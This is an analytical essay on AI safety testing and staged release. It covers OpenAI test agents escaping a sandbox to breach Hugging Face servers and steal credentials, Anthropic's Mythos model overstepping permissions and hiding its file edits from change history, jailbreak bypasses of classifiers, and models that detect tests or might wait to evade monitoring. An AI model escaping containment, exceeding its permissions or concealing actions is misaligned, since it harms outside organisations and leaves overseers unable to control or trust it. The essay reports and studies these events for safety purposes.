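### Damage and repairs

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and gained administrative control of one connected group of machines. They took passwords and other credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. They also tried to alter Hugging Face's code, but the change never went into use. The agents used two outside services as well, storing material in a customer's account on one and using another customer's application on the other as a base for the attack. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

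GPT-5.6 Sol never beat the Zero Energy network, but one Sol agent ran commands on a Hugging Face server after reproducing a technique another agent had found. Hugging Face had active defenders, who stopped the attack only after it had spread. Real targets can be easier than a hardened practice network, and a model that fails alone may succeed with help from others.

The escape also contaminated later tests. On 19 July, agents using a different unreleased model came across material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrative access to part of OpenAI's research systems. This activity finally set off the alert.

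OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running, removed the package service from its research environment and rebuilt the affected systems. By 25 July it had stopped all use and training of the research model. It promised stronger isolation, wider monitoring of agents' reasoning, more alignment training and a central incident team. In August it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use it.

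### Containing an ability that nobody has measured

A sandbox is strong enough for a cyber evaluation only if the agent cannot find a way through it, and finding ways through computer defences is the ability that the evaluation measures. Testers therefore have to estimate the result in order to run the test safely. Engineers can design the barrier around a test track from the car's weight and top speed, but testers have no such figures for a sandbox.

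OpenAI says it chose its controls based on its understanding of the threat at the time. Underestimating the threat can harm both the test and the systems outside it. An agent that escapes may look up the answers or interfere with the scoring, in which case the score no longer measures what the testers intended.

Even carefully designed evaluations can contain mistakes. Experts from a security company and a national cyber agency worked on Zero Energy, but the models still used a configuration mistake in it. That mistake was inside the practice network, so it only made the test easier. A similar mistake in the outer boundary could have let the models out. Road tests have also hurt people who never agreed to take part. But a test car endangers only people near it, while an agent with an internet connection can reach almost any organisation.

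### Safer tests and what they cost

Trying out the sandbox on a weaker model first is a good way to find broken tasks and obvious gaps, but it gives little evidence about whether the sandbox will hold a stronger model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on a network that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, beat every time, so a barrier's success against Sol would have been no evidence that it could hold Astra.

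Cutting every outside connection gives much stronger protection. Testers would load all the necessary software beforehand, on machines with no link to the rest of the company. But real attackers search the web, download tools and break into cloud services, so an agent that can't do these things may look less capable than it is. The model also usually runs on a separate cluster of expensive chips. Unless testers move those chips onto the isolated network too, at least one connection remains.

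Using fewer agents reduces the chance that any of them escapes. Suppose each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out by itself. With 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−2) ≈ 86%

With 100 agents, the chance that at least one escapes is about 1%. If the agents can communicate, as they could in July, one escape may let all of them out. But a small test misses rare successes. If a model can break into a certain kind of system in 1% of attempts, there is a 37% chance that all 100 agents will fail. At $168 an attempt, a criminal could make 1,000 attempts for $168,000 and would almost certainly succeed. A small test would also have missed how the July agents organised themselves in large numbers, which was the most surprising thing about them.

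Stop conditions work best if testers write them before the run. A rule that any activity outside the assigned machines ends the evaluation would have stopped the run on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The on-call staff had linked the alert to ExploitGym, but they had to decide for themselves what it meant. Such a rule ends some runs before testers learn how far the agent could get. It also needs precise limits, because network scanning is normal in a hacking test when it targets the practice machines.

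No team can read the output of thousands of agents as they work, so automated monitors have to apply the rule. Unlike a classifier that blocks an agent's actions, a monitor that only watches need not make the agent less capable. OpenAI says its monitoring for released products would have flagged the July activity as unsafe, which suggests that the company gave up this protection for little benefit. The monitor must keep its records where the agents cannot change them, and testers still have to allow for agents that behave differently if they notice the monitor.

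Testers could notify likely targets before a test, with almost no loss of realism if the agents do not know about the notice. The notice could give the dates of the test, the addresses that any stray traffic would come from and a telephone number. Hugging Face was a likely target, since one of OpenAI's agents had already tried to find a file there in May using a stranger's exposed credentials. Such a notice might have helped Hugging Face identify the source of the attack within hours. However, notifying an organisation does not amount to getting its consent, and an organisation that receives notices from every AI company will soon have trouble acting on them.

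Checking that every task has a solution would remove one cause of the July attack, and for single programs the check doesn't make the test less realistic. The check is harder for a network like Zero Energy, which is realistic partly because its builders do not know a way in. A model too weak to break into such a network faces the same pressure as the agents given impossible tasks. My recommendation would depend on the purpose of the evaluation, but I would generally start with few agents and no outside connection, and add agents or connections only after the monitors and stop conditions have worked in earlier runs.

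### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Other states had already complained in August, when the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues objected in a letter that the agent had escaped its testing environment. In its announcement, Iowa accused OpenAI of running the test "without reasonable controls or oversight".

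The best evidence for California comes from OpenAI's own report. By the end of May, agents had reached the internet without permission and used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face. In June they took over the package service. OpenAI resumed the tests two days after discovering how serious the takeover was, with the models' usual safeguards still off. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of similar incidents across the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had disclosed agents escaping sandboxes to cheat.

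OpenAI's report, published before the suit, also includes facts that could support a defence. Before restarting the tests, OpenAI had repaired the flaws it knew about and told the service's maker about the vulnerability. The agents then escaped through a different flaw that nobody had known about. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, below the "Critical" level of its cyber risk scale, which is reserved for models that can attack hardened targets without human help. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the message board. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

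The dispute is largely about how precisely someone had to foresee the harm. American courts in negligence cases usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Hardly anyone would have predicted that 700 agents would organise an attack to investigate a grading rule, but by July it was reasonable to expect that agents would get out again and misuse somebody's credentials. California may have more trouble showing who knew what, because OpenAI pieced together some of the May and June events only afterwards. But the company's own staff had seen the warnings, so it is a poor excuse that its leaders did not hear of them.

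Similar escapes happened elsewhere that summer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. OpenAI could cite these escapes as a sign that its precautions were normal for the industry, but they also make it harder for any developer to call the next one unforeseeable. The suit also carries a risk, since companies may respond by publishing less. METR acknowledges that it weighed a similar risk when negotiating its text with OpenAI, because harsh findings could discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators.

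## Releasing general-purpose models and robots in stages

Many developers release a general-purpose model to a few users first and add more as evidence accumulates, much as Waymo did with its taxis and surgeons do with new devices. But the number of users is a poorer guide to risk than the number of cars or patients, because one user may ask the model for a recipe while another gives it the passwords to a power company's network.

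### Conditions for an informative stage

A stage produces useful evidence at an acceptable risk only if five conditions hold:

- the system has so little authority that a failure does limited damage
- people use it enough for the failure to occur
- someone notices the failure
- the developer has decided beforehand which results will widen, stop or reverse the release
- the developer can withdraw the system

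Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, similarly propose widening what an agent may do only where there is evidence of bounded authority, failure detection, safe recovery and human control.

A weak monitor has the same effect as a smaller trial. If a failure occurs with probability p in each session and monitoring catches a share d of failures, the chance that n sessions reveal at least one is

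1 − (1 − p·d)^n

A 95% chance of detecting a failure at least once requires about 3/(p·d) sessions, where p is the probability that the failure occurs in a session and d is the probability that the monitor catches it when it does. A failure that occurs once in a million sessions therefore takes about three million sessions to detect with a perfect monitor, and about six million with one that misses half of the cases.

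### Anthropic's staff as the first users

Early signs in training suggested that Claude Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's systems, so for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use. The model passed, and employees began using it on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that a few dozen significant incidents followed. When a researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation, it shut down every other user's similar evaluations, despite warnings to be careful. In another case, an early version published internal code on a public web page against the user's wishes. In a third, it found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then kept its edits out of the change history.

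The tests before internal use had not made this danger clear. Anthropic explains that its automated audits struggle to imitate long sessions on networked computers, where such incidents occurred. A one-day review also leaves little time for long sessions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* stresses that the most concerning behaviour emerged only in monitored use after the review. Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response and found no clear cover-ups in the final version.

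This stage succeeded in finding faults. Employees used the model heavily, and software that later checked transcripts of their sessions found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. A small pilot would almost certainly have missed them.

The stage did much less to limit the model's authority. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) explains that Mythos Preview could not manage access controls but had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that worried the company, including undermining safety research and planting hidden flaws in code. An AI company that starts with its own staff exposes some of its most sensitive systems first, unlike drone operators, who start over farmland. Anthropic had also shared early versions with some outside pilot users. It says it did not know how risky these versions were when it first deployed them internally.

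Monitoring can also have gaps. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a summary by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic's August risk report covers an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. The summary also describes a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic will use only internally, so outsiders have to rely on the company's own account of it.

### From fifty partners to the public

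Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public in April because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The table shows how access to the model and its successors changed.

| Date in 2026 | Who had access | Main evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic employees | 24-hour alignment review |
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Internal use and a full set of safety tests |
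| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | Work with the first partners |
| 9 June | The public (Fable 5) and partners (Mythos 5) | Attempts to defeat new safeguards |
| 12 June | No customers | – |
| 26 June | Selected American organisations (Mythos 5) | Government approval |
| 1 July | The public again (Fable 5) | An improved safeguard |

The first outside users included Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 organisations that maintain critical software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. The terms limited them to cybersecurity work, and Anthropic urged them not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that was hard to reverse. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by June, which shows that the model was useful to defenders.

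The absence of misuse by the partners is weak evidence about the danger that had kept the model from the public. The partners were vetted organisations with strong reasons to protect their own software, so we would expect no misuse from them even if the model were dangerous in other hands. Anthropic therefore needed different evidence for a public release.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has classifiers that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that outsiders competing for rewards had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. It also reported that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

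If each hour counts as one trial, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the discovery rate at one universal jailbreak per 333 hours of work. A hundred equally skilled attackers working eight hours a day would work that many hours in half a day. Five times as much testing without a discovery would extend that time to about two days. Anthropic aimed to make attacks slow and difficult enough to detect, but did not claim that the safeguards were unbreakable. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks. The public release therefore depends on monitoring at least as much as on the tests before launch.

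Anthropic also lacked a clear public criterion for this step. In April it had said it would release such a model once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet built good enough safeguards and knew of no other developer that had. Seven days later it launched Fable 5 and called the model's safeguards robust enough. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch, so rapid progress is plausible. But without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards had improved enough or Anthropic had changed its standard.

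### Withdrawing a model

The ability to reverse a release was tested within three days, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A developer that runs a model on its own or its partners' servers can evidently withdraw it quickly. The withdrawal also cut off the defenders who were using the models to find flaws.

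The order followed a report by Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic then gave the same task to weaker models, and all of them, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but this was the right comparison to make. The result suggests that the bypass gave attackers little they could not already get from weaker models.

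Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past them still cannot reach the dangerous ones. A bypass that reaches only the probably harmless requests, as this one did, reveals a weakness before anyone does serious harm. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

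Access returned in stages. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos first, according to Fortune (2026), and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone but still limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners. A developer can also widen a release by giving existing users access to more of what the model can do. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists an earlier update that did this by reducing false alarms in Fable 5's biology safeguards.

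Neither side had a rule for when to withdraw a model. Anthropic argued that recalling models over one narrow bypass would halt new releases across the industry. It has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's bypass would presumably score low on added ability. The proposal commits Anthropic to act immediately on the most severe class of jailbreaks. It would settle more disputes if it also stated which scores justify taking a model offline.

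### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties precautions to ratings of a model's capabilities. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI therefore has a criterion before it knows how a model will be rated. By contrast, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company's decision to withhold Mythos Preview.

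OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, yet both are in public use with safeguards against hacking. OpenAI's restrictions at this stage are therefore mainly limits on what the models will do for a user, whereas Anthropic also reserves a less restricted version for selected organisations. At OpenAI, too, employees are among the first real users.

A rating can be wrong if the estimate behind it is wrong. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below "Critical", but Sol agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

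### Robots run by general models

General-purpose models can now control robots, whose mistakes can injure people directly. Before letting a model control a robot, testers can ask it about physical danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which does this with text and images. The researchers generated undesirable situations from real scenes and hospital injury reports, then compared models' judgements with people's. A model guided by the best set of written rules agreed with people 84.3% of the time.

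ASIMOV measures whether a model can identify danger, as a proxy for harm. A model that correctly selects handle first as the safe way to offer a knife may still make the robot's arm swing the blade past someone's hand. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives two reasons for such failures: an instruction in words may leave out the relevant shapes and forces, and the same movement can have different consequences in different situations. For example, lowering a pan onto a table becomes dangerous if a child puts a hand there.

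Simulated trials add movement to the evaluation without putting anyone at risk. Suppose a general model controls a simulated humanoid and completes its task in 61 of 100 episodes. If the episodes are independent, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on those tasks is about 51% to 70%. The 39 failures would be a good reason not to let the model control a heavy robot near people, but the score doesn't show how many of them would have been dangerous.

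A trial on a factory production line goes further, because the robot handles real objects in a real workplace. Suppose a humanoid there picks and packs car parts with 96% success. If it handled 1,000 parts a day, it would fail 40 times. The 96% figure again measures task success, so it doesn't distinguish dropping a part, which would be an inconvenience, from hitting a worker's head, which could be fatal.

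*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that a completion rate also mixes safe successes with those achieved through unsafe behaviour. A robot could reach across a worker's face to put a part in the right box, and the trial would still count as a success. Testers can avoid this by recording safety separately from completion, for example by counting collisions, uses of excessive force and entries into a forbidden area. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, similarly recommend measuring constraint violations during the task as well as the final outcome.

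A production line is a good place to start, judged by the five conditions. It limits the objects the robot handles and the movements it makes, supervisors can see most failures, and the factory can return the work to people. It is harder to get enough use to detect rare injuries. If a robot injured someone once in 50,000 picks, testers would need about 150,000 picks for a 95% chance of seeing an injury, which would take 150 days at 1,000 picks a day. They would do better to set a limit on near misses in advance and stop the trial if the robot exceeds it. A success rate such as 96% cannot serve as that limit, because the rate may rise while the robot becomes more dangerous.

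Evidence from packing car parts also applies only to that task. Zhu and Cai conclude that work on robots and automated laboratories has shown feasibility within bounds, but not reliable operation without supervision in open settings. They also mention Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, previewed in August 2026, which proposes a common software layer through which agents could find and operate many kinds of devices. A factory or laboratory could then widen a model's authority just by connecting another machine, without a new trial unless someone required one.

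### What early stages can miss

Developers defend early release because real use reveals failures that testers did not imagine, and the Mythos incidents support this argument. Real use also avoids some problems with staged tests, such as the model suspecting that it is being tested. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, Anthropic's measurements of Mythos Preview's internal activity indicated that the model considered, without saying so, that it might be in a test.

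But good conduct in everyday work may not predict conduct when the stakes are high. Suppose a model completes 10 million sessions without serious misconduct, and one session in 100,000 gives it a real opportunity to do great harm. The record contains only 100 such opportunities, so by the rule of three, the model could still misuse up to 3% of them, at 95% confidence. If use grew a hundredfold, there would be 10,000 opportunities and, at that rate, up to about 300 harmful acts.

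A model that deliberately waited before misbehaving would make the record even less informative. Anthropic says a misaligned model could decide that it must not get caught, and do nothing noticeable for months after public release. It considers this very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, because they were poor at hiding their intentions and showed no warning signs. It gives that argument less weight for Mythos Preview, which was a larger step up in ability than earlier releases. Anthropic also claims that its assessment would probably have detected such a model. Redwood Research examines this claim and suggests that the assessment is not critical yet, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. This reason becomes weaker as models become more capable.

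A thousand copies of one model may all respond in the same way to the same misleading web page, whereas a thousand employees would make different mistakes at different times. Adding users who do similar work therefore provides less evidence than the same number of independent trials would. Developers can learn more by adding new kinds of work one at a time. They can also keep an older model ready to take over, as Anthropic does with Opus 4.8, although related models may share a fault. An advantage of identical copies is that a developer who finds a failure in one learns about all of them, and can fix them all with a single correction.

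None of these measures helps once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. People can copy the weights, remove the safeguards and keep using the model after the developer withdraws it. The shutdown of 12 June would have been impossible if the weights had been public. Theft of the weights would have the same effect. Restraint by one company also does not bind the others. In June Anthropic expected many competitors to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release their models without safeguards against misuse.

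A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can first offer access through its own servers. That stage would reveal accidents and common misuse while the developer could still withdraw the model. It would not show what people could do after removing the safeguards, so the developer would have to remove them itself and test that version before publishing the weights.
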